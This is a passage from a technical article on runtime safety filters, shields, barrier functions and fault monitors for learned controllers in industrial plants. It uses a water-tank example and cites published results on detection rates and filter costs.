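The filter passes on any inflow within this limit and reduces any larger inflow to the limit. If a faulty policy outputs 0.4 at 1.9 m, the tank receives 0.1. Zero inflow is permitted at every level up to 2.0 m, so the filter always has a safe option. The same reasoning applies every minute, so the tank never overflows.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that are within the limits now from states where the plant can also be kept within them from then on. A filter has to keep the plant in the second, smaller set. Control engineers call this a control invariant set, because from every state in it, some available action keeps the plant in the set. The two sets are the same for the tank, but not for most plants. The main filter designs differ in how they find the smaller set.

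### Fixed limits and interlocks

The simplest filter clamps the action between two constants, regardless of the plant's state. Clamping the tank's inflow at 0.2 would stop the level from rising in normal operation, but then nobody could fill the tank, and it would still overflow if the outlet were blocked.

An interlock adds a measurement and a threshold, such as "above 1.6 m, close the inlet". The threshold is the height of the rim minus 0.4 m, the most the valve can add in a minute. Even with a blocked outlet, the tank never overflows as long as the reading is right, the valve closes and the inflow never exceeds 0.4 m per minute. A PLC can run the rule as a single comparison, and anyone can check it.

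But an interlock doesn't depend on how much inflow the policy commands, so the tank can't hold a steady level above 1.6 m. The limit of 2.0 − h lets the tank hold a steady level of up to 1.8 m, where the permitted inflow equals the normal outflow.

### Switching to a simpler controller

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the Simplex architecture as a design for process control. The architecture pairs the unproven controller with a simpler one that engineers have verified, and a decision module chooses between them at every step. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the module switches to the verified controller when the unproven controller's action may be unsafe, and switches back when the system is safe and stable again.

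Engineers have to supply the trusted controller and its recoverable states, from which it can keep the plant safe indefinitely. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a common rule for when to switch to the trusted controller. The rule shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the plant's state can move in one time step, and switches as soon as the state leaves the smaller region.

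The three-leaf decision tree from the previous section would make a good trusted controller for the tank. Even with the outlet blocked, its first row raises the level to at most 1.65 m, its second to at most 1.95 m, and its third adds no water, so every level from 0 to 2.0 m is recoverable. The common rule, which uses only the level, switches to the tree at 1.6 m. A module that also checks the proposed inflow can switch later, when h + u exceeds 2.0. If the faulty policy proposes 0.4 at 1.9 m, the tree takes over and closes the inlet, whereas the filter above would have allowed 0.1.

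Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is complex and finely tuned. The secondary controller uses control laws with more than 25 years of service, taken from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

The guarantee depends on the hardware and software as well as the control logic. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the decision module and the trusted controller must both run in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash that stops either removes the protection. Sha suggests putting the trusted part on a separate chip. In a plant, the policy could run on its own computer and everything else on a PLC.

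Physical faults are harder to handle. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note that a fault can change how the plant responds, so the original design may no longer work. They therefore add an uncertainty monitor and a more robust controller. If the tank's inlet valve sticks open, neither the tree nor any other filter that acts through that valve can stop the overflow. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) relaxes a different requirement by replacing the advance proof of the trusted controller with checks during operation.

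### Shields built from a logical specification

Some safety rules cover several steps, and it can be hard to work out by hand what they imply for the current action. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute the filter from the rules instead. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and the outflow is between 0 and 1. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

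Engineers write these rules in temporal logic and supply a coarse model that covers everything the plant might do. A program combines the two into a game. In each round, the plant can behave in any way the model allows, and the controller picks an action. The program finds every state from which the controller can avoid ever breaking a rule, however the plant behaves. The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the game in these states.

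For the hot-water tank, the game has 602 states, and the program built the shield in less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because an opened valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add six litres while nothing flows out. The 93-litre limit appears in none of the rules.

A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions, or it can check the chosen action and replace it only if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, under the model's assumptions, the rules always hold and the shield forbids no more than it has to. If the real inflow reached 2.5 litres a second, more than the model allows, opening the valve at 93 litres could take the tank to 100.5 even though the shield had followed its model correctly. The method also needs a finite number of game states, so continuous measurements have to be divided into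 ranges. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses a newer technique that handles some continuous quantities directly.

### Barrier functions and the nearest safe action

Barrier functions, which can prove that a finished closed loop is safe, can also restrict actions one at a time. Let m(h) = 2.0 − h be the tank's remaining margin. The filter requires

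m(h') ≥ (1 − γ) m(h)

where h' is the next level and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the plant may use up its margin. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's choice:

minimise (u − u_policy)² subject to m(h') ≥ (1 − γ) m(h)

With the outlet blocked, the condition becomes u ≤ γ(2.0 − h), so γ = 1 gives the filter from the start of this section. With γ = 0.5, the level can rise by at most half the remaining distance to the rim each minute, so the filter reduces the faulty policy's action at 1.9 m from 0.4 to 0.05.

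For a plant that moves continuously, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding condition

∇m(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(m(x)) ≥ 0

The first term is the rate at which the margin changes under action u, for a plant whose motion is f(x) + g(x)u. The function α is zero at zero and grows with the margin, so the margin is allowed to shrink quickly when the plant is far from the limit but not at all when it is at the limit. Because the condition is linear in u, finding the nearest safe action is a quadratic program, which is a standard problem even with many valves and heaters.

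Solving the program is easier than finding a valid m. A safe action must exist in every state where m is zero or more, given what the actuators can do. For the tank with the long inlet pipe, m = 2.0 − h fails this test, because no command can stop the water already in the pipe. Subtracting that water as well gives a valid function,

m = 2.0 − h − (water in the pipe)

but it is expensive. At a steady inflow of 0.2 the pipe holds 0.8, so the filter won't let the tank hold a level above 1.0 m.

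Depending on γ, a filter can also change the behaviour of a network that was already safe. Between 1 and 2 m the tank's network commands exactly 0.4(2.0 − h), so a filter with γ of 0.4 or more never changes its commands. With γ = 0.3, the filter intervenes every minute once the level passes 0.67 m, and the tank settles at 1.33 m instead of 1.5 m. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that these filters can create unwanted resting points, endless oscillations or even unbounded motion in a system that was stable without them. They propose tuning the controller and the filter together, and do so for linear systems.

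### Filters that plan ahead

A predictive filter accepts an action only if it can find a safe way to continue afterwards. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, search at each step for a plan of N actions that

- starts as close as possible to the policy's action,
- keeps every predicted state and action within its limits, and
- ends in a terminal set, where a known controller can keep the plant safe for good.

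The filter applies only the first action of the plan, then plans again. If it finds no new plan, it follows the rest of the last one, which leads to the terminal set. Engineers have to supply the plant model, the limits, and the terminal set with its controller. Finding a small terminal set is usually much easier than finding the whole control invariant set, because the terminal set can be a region around a familiar steady state.

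Suppose the tank with the long pipe has a constant outflow of 0.2, and the filter is set to close the inlet after the current command. The filter then allows only an inflow that keeps the level at or below 2.0 m until the pipe is empty.

| Minute | Level (m) | Policy asks for | Filter permits | Command sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
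| 2 | 1.40 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.80 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

The filter makes two small cuts, both while the tank is at most 70% full, which lower the peak level from 2.16 m to 2.00 m. With this delay the network still overcorrects, and the level keeps swinging between about 0.9 and 2.0 m.

The example also shows how a predictive filter can run out of safe actions. If the outlet blocks at minute 1, the 1.6 m of water in the pipe will overflow the tank whatever the filter does. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, write that even minor deviations from the assumed model can make the filter fail, and *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) adds sensor noise as a cause. The 2021 method solves a second problem that minimizes violations of the limits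 instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. This guides the plant back to states where the ordinary filter works. The original method also has a version for uncertain models, which tightens the limits at each future step and guarantees safety with a chosen probability.

### When the filter and the policy share a sensor

All these designs rely on measurements. Suppose the policy and the filter both use a level sensor that reads 0.6 m low. At a true level of 2.0 m, the sensor reads 1.4 m, so the filter permits an inflow of up to 0.6. The policy's command of 0.24 is well within that limit. With the normal outflow of 0.2, the level reaches 2.04 m. The filter worked as designed but did not intervene, because it used the same faulty reading as the policy.

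The result is different if the filter has its own accurate sensor. Starting from 1.5 m, the misled policy raises the level to 1.7 m in the first minute. Its next output is an inflow of 0.36, which the filter reduces to 0.30, and the level reaches 1.8 m. From then on, the filter holds the inflow at 0.20 and the level stays 20 cm below the rim.

Engineers could instead keep the shared sensor and allow for its error by subtracting 0.6 m from the limit. But when the sensor is accurate, the tank could then be filled to only 1.2 m, below the 1.5 m it is meant to hold. A second sensor is usually better, and it should be a different type, because two identical sensors in the same dirty water can drift together. A shared power supply or calibration mistake would defeat the filter in the same way.

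### Why the guarantee survives retraining

The tank's filter limits inflow to 2.0 − h whatever the policy outputs, so the argument for the filter holds whether the policy is the present network, a retrained one or a random number generator.

Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose nobody can verify a fast sorting program, but checking that a list is in order is quick. A small wrapper lets the program move items but not alter them, then checks the result. If the check fails or the program takes too long, a slow but proven method sorts the list. The output is therefore correct even if someone later replaces the fast program with another program or a person.

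Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter that corrects unsafe flying in fighter jets. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet. An automatic system, installed on those jets less than two years earlier, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The system works the same way whoever or whatever is flying. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that a company can change the main controller without repeating the safety verification, but they add that it still needs some confidence in that controller.

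Changes to the plant can stop these rules from working. If a company fits a larger pump that can add 0.6 m a minute, the interlock at 1.6 m no longer works, because the level can rise from 1.6 to 2.2 m in a minute. The limit of 2.0 − h still works with the new pump, as long as the valve delivers the inflow that the filter commands. Both rules fail if the rim is lowered.

### A test on a simulated chemical reactor

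Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, tested a filter on a simulated reactor whose reaction gives off heat. The policy sets the coolant temperature between 285 and 315 kelvin, and the reactor must stay between 345 and 355 kelvin. The team first computed the largest control invariant set, which contains every state from which coolant settings can keep the reactor within its limits indefinitely.

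Their filter, called the Safety Supervisor, predicts the next state under the proposed action. If the predicted state falls outside the set, the supervisor immediately retrains the policy and gets a new action from it. If a fixed number of attempts fail, the supervisor takes an action from a table of safe ones. The trials had 10,000 episodes of 200 six-second steps, so each episode covered 20 minutes.

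| Arrangement | Episodes in which the reactor left the set |
|---|---|
| Policy alone, no disturbances | 7.91% |
| With supervisor, no disturbances | 0 |
| Disturbances present, supervisor ignores them | 0.28% |
| Disturbances present, supervisor checks the worst case | 0 |

The policy's weights changed during the supervised runs, so the results also support the argument about retraining. The zeros were expected, because the supervisor and the simulated reactor used the same equations and the team had already proved that the method works in that case. The 0.28% failure rate is probably the best guide to a real plant, because those 28 failures came from disturbances missing from the supervisor's model, and every model of a real reactor is incomplete.

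### What a filter costs

Filters often reduce performance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (2022), a filter prevented every violation in a simulated task, but the filtered controller earned slightly less reward than the unfiltered ones. A filter enforces the safety limits without accounting for the purpose of the plant, so the safe action closest to the policy's choice may not be the best safe one.

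Many interventions are also unnecessary. On a tank with a working outlet, an inflow of 0.2 at 1.9 m is harmless, but a filter designed to stay safe even if the outlet is blocked cuts it to 0.1. Corsi and colleagues put a shield around five policies that steer a simulated particle past obstacles. The shield replaced 5.3 to 11.0% of their actions, even though the policies' collision rates without it were only 0.21 to 0.62%. Some of these interventions can be avoided. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* reports that its filter makes far fewer interventions in safe states than an earlier version did.

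Computing time varies widely with the design. Bo and colleagues' worst-case check took an average of 0.20 seconds of each six-second step, and a retraining attempt took about two seconds, so the supervisor had time for two attempts. The shield for the particle policies held 1,000 logical formulas and made each episode take 31 to 40 times as long to compute. A slowdown of that size would be a problem for a fast robot but rarely for a process controller that acts once a minute, because a small network runs in a tiny fraction of a second. For very fast systems, *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the quadratic program with a formula derived in advance.

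For a plant, the computation done before operation is more likely to be the obstacle. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that the standard method for computing an exact safe set doesn't work beyond six continuous state variables. Filters that learn the safe set with a neural network can handle more than 40, but they lose the formal guarantee. In the same paper, a filter for a simulated car allowed no violations by simulating a fallback manoeuvre at each step. This worked because the car is always safe once it has stopped. Many plants have no such state. An exothermic reactor can overheat if the controller does nothing, so its designers have to find a fallback that works.

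### Filtering during training or afterwards

A company can add a filter to a finished policy without retraining it, which is often the only option for a controller that someone else supplied. But the policy was then trained without the filter, and Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) say in *CBF-RL* that this can make the combined system overly cautious.

A policy trained with a filter in place can learn to work within the limits and explore without causing damage. Training may also be faster. On the hot-water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues' shielded learners reached the best policy in much less time than unshielded ones. Bo and colleagues didn't run their supervisor in the first stage of training, but used the invariant set to choose starting states and penalised departures from it. The resulting policies failed in 8.42% of test episodes on average, compared with 34.30% for policies trained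 without the set. With five times as much training, the policies trained without the set still failed in 14.58% of episodes.

A policy trained with a filter can come to depend on it. When the filter replaces an unsafe action during training, the training program can either penalise the policy or give it the reward that the safe replacement earned. If the policy receives that reward, training does not discourage unsafe actions. Suppose a tank policy earns more reward for a higher level. With the filter on, the policy can do well by always requesting an inflow of 0.4, because the filter trims the inflow and the level settles at 1.8 m. Only the filter now prevents an overflow, so the plant has lost a layer of protection, and the tank overflows within two minutes if the filter fails.

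Penalties discourage this but can also keep the learner from finding the best solution. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid worlds, only a shielded learner without penalties found the shortest path. Alshiekh and colleagues advise keeping the shield on after training even when penalties are used, because the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* proposes a more gradual signal that adds each action's predicted safety margin to the reward, so that the policy learns to stay away from the limit before the filter has to act.

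Yang and colleagues go further and remove the filter after training. Their humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without it. The reactor results suggest that removing the filter would be unwise for a hazardous process. After retraining under the supervisor, Bo and colleagues' policy failed in 0.02% of episodes when it ran alone, which at 20 minutes per episode is about one failure in ten weeks of operation. The episodes started from random states, some close to the limits, so a plant in steady operation might fail less often, but a reactor's owner would be unlikely to accept the risk when the filter is already available.

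### Certifying part of the range in advance

Proofs about the network can reduce the need for the filter. As proved earlier, the tank network's reading and inflow never add up to more than 2.0 for readings from 0.5 to 2.0 m. This is the filter's condition, u ≤ 2.0 − h, with the reading in place of the level. The condition also holds below 0.5 m, because the inflow never exceeds 0.4. This network would therefore be just as safe without the filter, as long as the sensor is accurate and the weights stay the same.

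Larger networks rarely pass verification across their whole input range. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 particle policies and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. They then divided the input range into regions, used sampling to find those that looked safe, and had the verifier prove them safe. This took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy. The shield runs only in the remaining regions, which the program merges into larger blocks so that it can quickly check whether the current input lies in one.

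The shield was then active 29 to 45% of the time instead of always, and computing took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield, compared with 31 to 40 times before. There were still no collisions. In a second task, where a robot navigated without a map, the shield's active time fell to between 1.3 and 62%, depending on the policy. Those figures come with a weaker guarantee because the team skipped the formal proof to save time and relied on the sampling.

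This approach loses part of the filter's main advantage, because the regions are certified for only one set of weights. After retraining, a company has to repeat the offline work or run the shield everywhere until it has.

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, partly solve this problem by splitting the policy in two. A large network condenses camera images and written instructions into a short list of numbers. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, chooses the action from these numbers and the readings of dedicated safety sensors. The team analyses only the small network and requires it to be safe for every list of numbers the large one could send. Engineers could therefore retrain the large network without affecting the certificate, as long as they don't change the small one.

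| Simulated task | Share of inputs certified | Steps overridden | Violations without filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple playground | 99.4% | 0.09% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom network | 78.9% | 0.12% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, pretrained network | 91.2% | 1.13% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

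With the filter, none of the tasks had any violations. The low override rates are a poor measure of how much the filter reduces performance. In the third row, it changed about one action in 90, and the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. A plant's owner should therefore measure the loss in output directly. The certificates are also statistical. The method's target is for at most 0.5% of the certified region to be unsafe, with 99.99% confidence.

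The team also tested the system on a real indoor robot. Over 18 runs, it reached its goal 61.1% of the time with or without the filter, but the filter cut the collision rate from 27.8% to zero. Zero collisions in 18 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, so the comparison shows that the filter helps but not that the robot is safe. The division of labour should suit process plants, where a few dedicated sensors already measure the critical quantities, such as level, temperature and pressure. As on the tank, the protection works only while those sensors are properly calibrated.

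## Monitors that detect when assumptions fail

Every proof and filter assumes something about the plant. The tank's network is safe if the level sensor reads at most 0.5 m low, the outflow stays at 0.2 m a minute and the inlet valve delivers the inflow that the network commands. Any of these can change after the proof. A runtime monitor checks such assumptions while the plant operates and raises an alarm when one fails.

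The simplest monitors check limits and rates of change. The tank's inflow can raise the level by at most 0.4 m a minute, even with the outlet blocked, so a reading that jumps by 0.5 m in a minute points to a faulty sensor. The alarm limit has to be lower than the safety limit. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), which also uses a water tank as its example, points out that an alarm set at the maximum level would sound only after the tank had overflowed.

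Limit checks miss faults that stay within the normal range. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, simulates cyberattacks on two industrial processes at four levels of severity. At the two mildest levels, every altered value stays within the range allowed for its instrument and so does not trigger a limit alarm. One of the attacks replays earlier readings in place of live ones.

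### Comparing predictions with measurements

A stronger check uses the plant model. Each minute, the monitor predicts the next reading from the present one and compares it with what the sensor reports. The difference is called the residual:

r = y' − (y + u − 0.2)

Suppose the tank is steady at 1.5 m and the outflow falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The network commands an inflow of 0.2, so the model predicts a reading of 1.5 m. The actual reading is 1.6 m, so the residual is 0.1 m after one step.

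This fault would not make the tank overflow, because the level would settle at 1.75 m. But it halves the sensor error the tank can tolerate, from 0.5 to 0.25 m. Engineers learn from the alarm that their proof no longer covers the plant, while there is still time to act.

A constant sensor offset leaves no residual at all. If the sensor reads b metres low, then y = h − b, and the next reading is

y' = h' − b = (h + u − 0.2) − b = y + u − 0.2

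which is exactly what the monitor predicted, however large b is. In the earlier example with an offset of 0.6 m, every reading matches the prediction from the one before, and the tank overflows without an alarm.

The monitor could detect the offset only as it appears. A sudden shift of 0.6 m produces one large residual and then none. A drift of 0.01 m a minute reaches the same offset in an hour, but its residuals are too small to stand out from ordinary noise.

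Only a second measurement can reveal an existing offset. Another level sensor would differ from the first by 0.6 m, although a third sensor or a float switch at a known height may be needed to tell which one is wrong. If the tank drained by gravity, a flow meter on the outlet would also help, because the outflow would depend on the true level. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, explain that a monitor has to infer a quantity it can't measure from how other quantities change. In the tank's model, nothing else depends on the true level, so the monitor can't infer it this way.

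A frozen sensor can be just as hard to detect. If it sticks at 1.5 m, the network commands 0.2, the model predicts no change and the residual is zero. Engineers can test for this by briefly changing the inflow and checking that the reading changes too.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

Real flows vary, so residuals are rarely zero even in a healthy plant. Suppose this variation makes the tank's residuals normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.03 m, and independent from one minute to the next. The fall in outflow from 0.2 to 0.1 moves the average residual to 0.1 m. The table shows how the alarm threshold affects detection of this fall.

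| Threshold (m) | False alarms | Chance of missing the fault in a given minute | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 66 a day | 9% | 1.1 minutes |
| 0.09 | 3.9 a day | 37% | 1.6 minutes |
| 0.12 | one in 11 days | 75% | 4.0 minutes |

If the outlet partly blocks once a year, the middle threshold gives about 1,400 false alarms for every real one, and operators would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Even at the strict false-alarm rate of 0.1% that Blakely uses, a monitor that checks once a minute would raise 1.4 false alarms a day.

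For small, lasting faults, it is better to add up the residuals over time. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method updates a running total S each minute:

S = max(0, S + r − k)

The constant k makes the total fall back toward zero in normal operation. If the outflow falls by only 0.03, the 0.12 m threshold takes about 12 hours on average to raise an alarm. CUSUM with k = 0.015 and a limit of 0.24 m on the total takes about 16 minutes, and raises a false alarm about once every two weeks.

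### Monitors derived from a proof

An engineer who writes these checks by hand may forget an assumption on which the safety proof relies. ModelPlex instead derives the checks from the verified model. A theorem prover turns the model into a formula about two successive measurements and proves that, whenever the formula is true, the model can explain what happened between them. For Mitsch and Platzer's tank, the formula requires

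−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
x' = x + f·t
x ≥ 0, x' ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

where x is the level, x' the next level, m the maximum, f the net inflow, t the time since the last control step and ε the longest time allowed between steps. The first line limits what the controller may do, the second describes the plant, and the third covers the remaining physical and timing assumptions.

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor:

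- A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valve.
- A model monitor compares successive measurements with the whole model.
- A prediction monitor checks whether the next state could be unsafe if the plant deviates from the model by up to a stated amount.

Mitsch and Platzer simulated a tank whose controller acts every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller commanded an unsafe inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the command with one that drained the tank. From 12 to 14 seconds, the level rose faster than the commanded flow would have raised it. The controller monitor did not flag this, because the command was permitted. The model monitor detected the disturbance at 14 seconds, when the controller next ran, and the disturbance was small enough for the fallback action to keep the tank safe.

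The method suits learned controllers because it needs only their commands. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes how to derive such a condition for a car and check it while treating the neural network as a black box. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses model monitors to detect when a system no longer behaves as modelled. The checks also take little computation. The tank's controller monitor contains 12 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators and its model monitor contains 58, which a PLC should handle easily.

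The guarantee still depends on assumed bounds. The version of the tank model that allows for sensor error assumes the measured level is within a known distance of the true level. If the real error is larger but constant, the readings remain consistent with each other and the monitor can miss it, as in the offset example.

### How quickly an alarm must come

An alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it:

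detection time + decision time + actuation time < time until harm

With the 0.6 m offset, the tank overflows about 3.8 minutes after the fault begins. A monitor that compares two level sensors once a minute and closes a valve that takes 30 seconds to shut would respond within about a minute and a half, more than two minutes before the overflow. An operator who needs five minutes to work out what is happening would be too late to prevent it.

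Delays in the plant count as actuation time. Suppose the tank with the four-minute inlet pipe is steady at 1.5 m when the same offset appears. The network raises the inflow to 0.4, the extra water starts to arrive four minutes later, and the tank overflows six and a half minutes after the offset appears. To prevent this, the valve at the far end of the pipe has to close within two and a half minutes, before the tank's level starts to rise.

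### Checking a certificate during operation

A certificate can prove safety for all future time, but only if a verifier can check it over the whole region of operation. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check it only where the plant might go next. Their certificate is a barrier function in the form of a ReLU network. At each step, the monitor

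1. measures the state,
2. computes a set that contains every state the plant could reach within a fixed time, using the plant model and the limits on the control inputs,
3. looks for unsafe states in that set, and
4. if it finds any, checks the certificate along the part of its boundary that the plant could reach.

The network is linear within each small region of the state space, so each check in the last step is a set of linear inequalities. The monitor doesn't need the policy's weights. If a check fails, the monitor raises an alarm and can trigger a fail-safe action.

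Henzinger and colleagues also work out how far ahead the monitor must look. If it measures the plant every ε seconds and the fail-safe action needs h seconds, each check has to cover the next

2ε + h

seconds. The calculation may take up to ε, its result has to remain valid for another ε until the next one is ready, and h must then still be left for the fail-safe action. The guarantee also requires every check to finish within ε.

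The team tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. They compared it with a conventional verifier on certificates of four sizes, using 323 runs from random starting states.

| Certificate network | Conventional verifier | Alarms, looking 40 steps ahead | Alarms, looking 200 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 units | valid, 50 s | 0 | 0 |
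| 4 layers of 8 units | valid, 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 units | no answer in 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 units | invalid, 6 s | 5 | 181 |

The monitor was most useful for the eight-layer network, where it found faults in a certificate that the verifier could neither prove nor refute within two hours. It found more faults when it looked further ahead, but an alarm means only that the certificate fails somewhere the satellite could go, so many of the runs with alarms might have ended safely.

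The average computing time stayed below 16 milliseconds per step, even when looking 200 steps (20 seconds) ahead. That is well within the control interval, although some checks may have taken too long. A process controller that acts once a minute would have far more time, but its plant model may also be larger and less accurate. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the fail-safe action may come too late when a system is already close to leaving its safe region.

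### Inputs unlike the training data

A policy can behave unpredictably when its inputs differ from those it was trained on, so many detectors score how unusual the current data are. One common score, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input is from the average of the training data, relative to their normal spread. For a single reading y, the squared distance is (y − μ)²/σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the training readings. If the tank's readings average 1.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, a reading of 1.9 m has a squared distance of 16. Another detector uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal data. A large reconstruction error suggests that the data are unfamiliar.

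Whether an input is familiar does not reliably indicate whether it is safe. The misleading readings from the tank with the 0.6 m offset are the same as those from a healthy tank that is filling up, so a detector cannot catch the fault without also raising an alarm every time someone fills the tank.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on an agent trained by reinforcement learning to land a simulated spacecraft. They introduced nine kinds of fault at step 166 of runs that lasted up to 500 steps. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a faulty step a higher score than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the share of normal steps that would raise an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of faulty ones.

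| Detector | AUROC | Average delay (steps) | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of several learned plant models | 0.874 | 272 | 38% |
| Statistics over a moving window | 0.839 | 49 | 38% |
| Density of the training data | 0.730 | 163 | 61% |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 | 74% |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 146 | 81% |

The detector with the best AUROC was the slowest of the eight to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score seen in fault-free validation data, and many faulty steps scored below it. The moving-window detector is probably the better choice for a plant, since it ranks faults almost as well and responds more than five times faster.

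The type of fault mattered even more. The best detector caught sensor noise and missing values within about one step. The best AUROC was only 0.697 when observations arrived late and 0.636 when the main engine's effect changed, and the detector that scored 0.636 never raised an alarm. CUSUM did no better than chance overall, perhaps because a landing spacecraft has no steady state to compare with. The results come from one agent and 20 runs per fault, so the ranking may not hold for a process plant.

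Mitsch suggests monitoring the safety margin instead of general unfamiliarity. If a controller runs closer to its limits in the real plant than it did in simulation, the difference may reveal an unknown operating condition before anything goes wrong.

### Predicting failures of a black-box policy

Another kind of monitor learns from past failures. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) monitors an agent's Q-values, its estimates of future reward. It groups states with similar Q-values and records which groups the agent passes through. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, then estimates, with a confidence interval, the probability that the run will end in a safety violation.

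The team tested it on 1,000 runs of each of three simulated tasks. The monitor predicted all 99 violations by an agent that balances a pole on a cart, all 132 by a car on a hill, and 40 of 59 collisions in motorway driving. The pole results show how the alarm rule trades early warning against false alarms:

| Alarm when this reaches 50% | False alarms | Average steps left | Fewest steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
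| Upper end of the confidence interval | 11 | 104.5 | 67 |
| The estimate itself | 2 | 96.5 | 46 |
| Lower end of the confidence interval | 0 | 83.4 | 8 |

The average warning time hardly differs between the first two rules, but the worst case falls from 67 steps to 46, and to 8 under the strictest rule. The timing condition has to hold in the worst case, so the average is a poor basis for choosing a rule. In the driving task, even the most cautious rule gave only three steps of warning on average, and sometimes one. It also gave 46 false alarms, more than the number of collisions it predicted.

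This method needs examples of failure. The pole monitor learned from 2,200 runs, of which 215 were unsafe, and a plant's owner could collect that many failures only in a simulator. The method also can't detect a constant sensor offset, a limitation it shares with any tool that examines only the policy.

### Detection rates on chemical processes

Researchers usually test process monitors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper. According to *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026), the data set contains 20 faults, with measurements every three minutes. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) lists 52 variables and reports that each fault in the test data begins after eight hours.

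Published results can look very good. The best method in *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reaches an F1 score of 0.896, where 1 would mean catching every fault with no false alarms. For several competing methods, the monitored statistic often stayed below the alarm limit after a fault began.

But most studies leave out faults 3, 9 and 15, which researchers widely regard as undetectable. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) includes all 20 faults and reports an average AUROC of about 0.77. It also warns that studies define detection differently, so their figures are hard to compare. The lower figure is more relevant to a plant's owner, who can't leave out the difficult faults.

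Results from simulators also transfer poorly to real plants. Blakely cites a benchmark by Hartung and colleagues, who tested 30 methods on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process and two pilot plants. The methods' average scores on the pilot plant data were far below those usually published for the simulator, and no method was consistently best.

Blakely's study applied the same kinds of disturbance to data from a simulated chemical process and a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. With false alarms limited to 0.1% and disturbances at the second of four severity levels, classical statistical detectors caught essentially all the disturbances in six of seven tests on the simulator. Neural detectors caught 89% or more in only two. Detection rates were lower on the facility's data, by varying amounts, and the neural detectors did worst. Methods that ranked well on the simulator tended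 to rank well on the facility's data too, so a company can use a simulator to help choose a detector, but not to predict how many faults it will catch.

### What should follow an alarm

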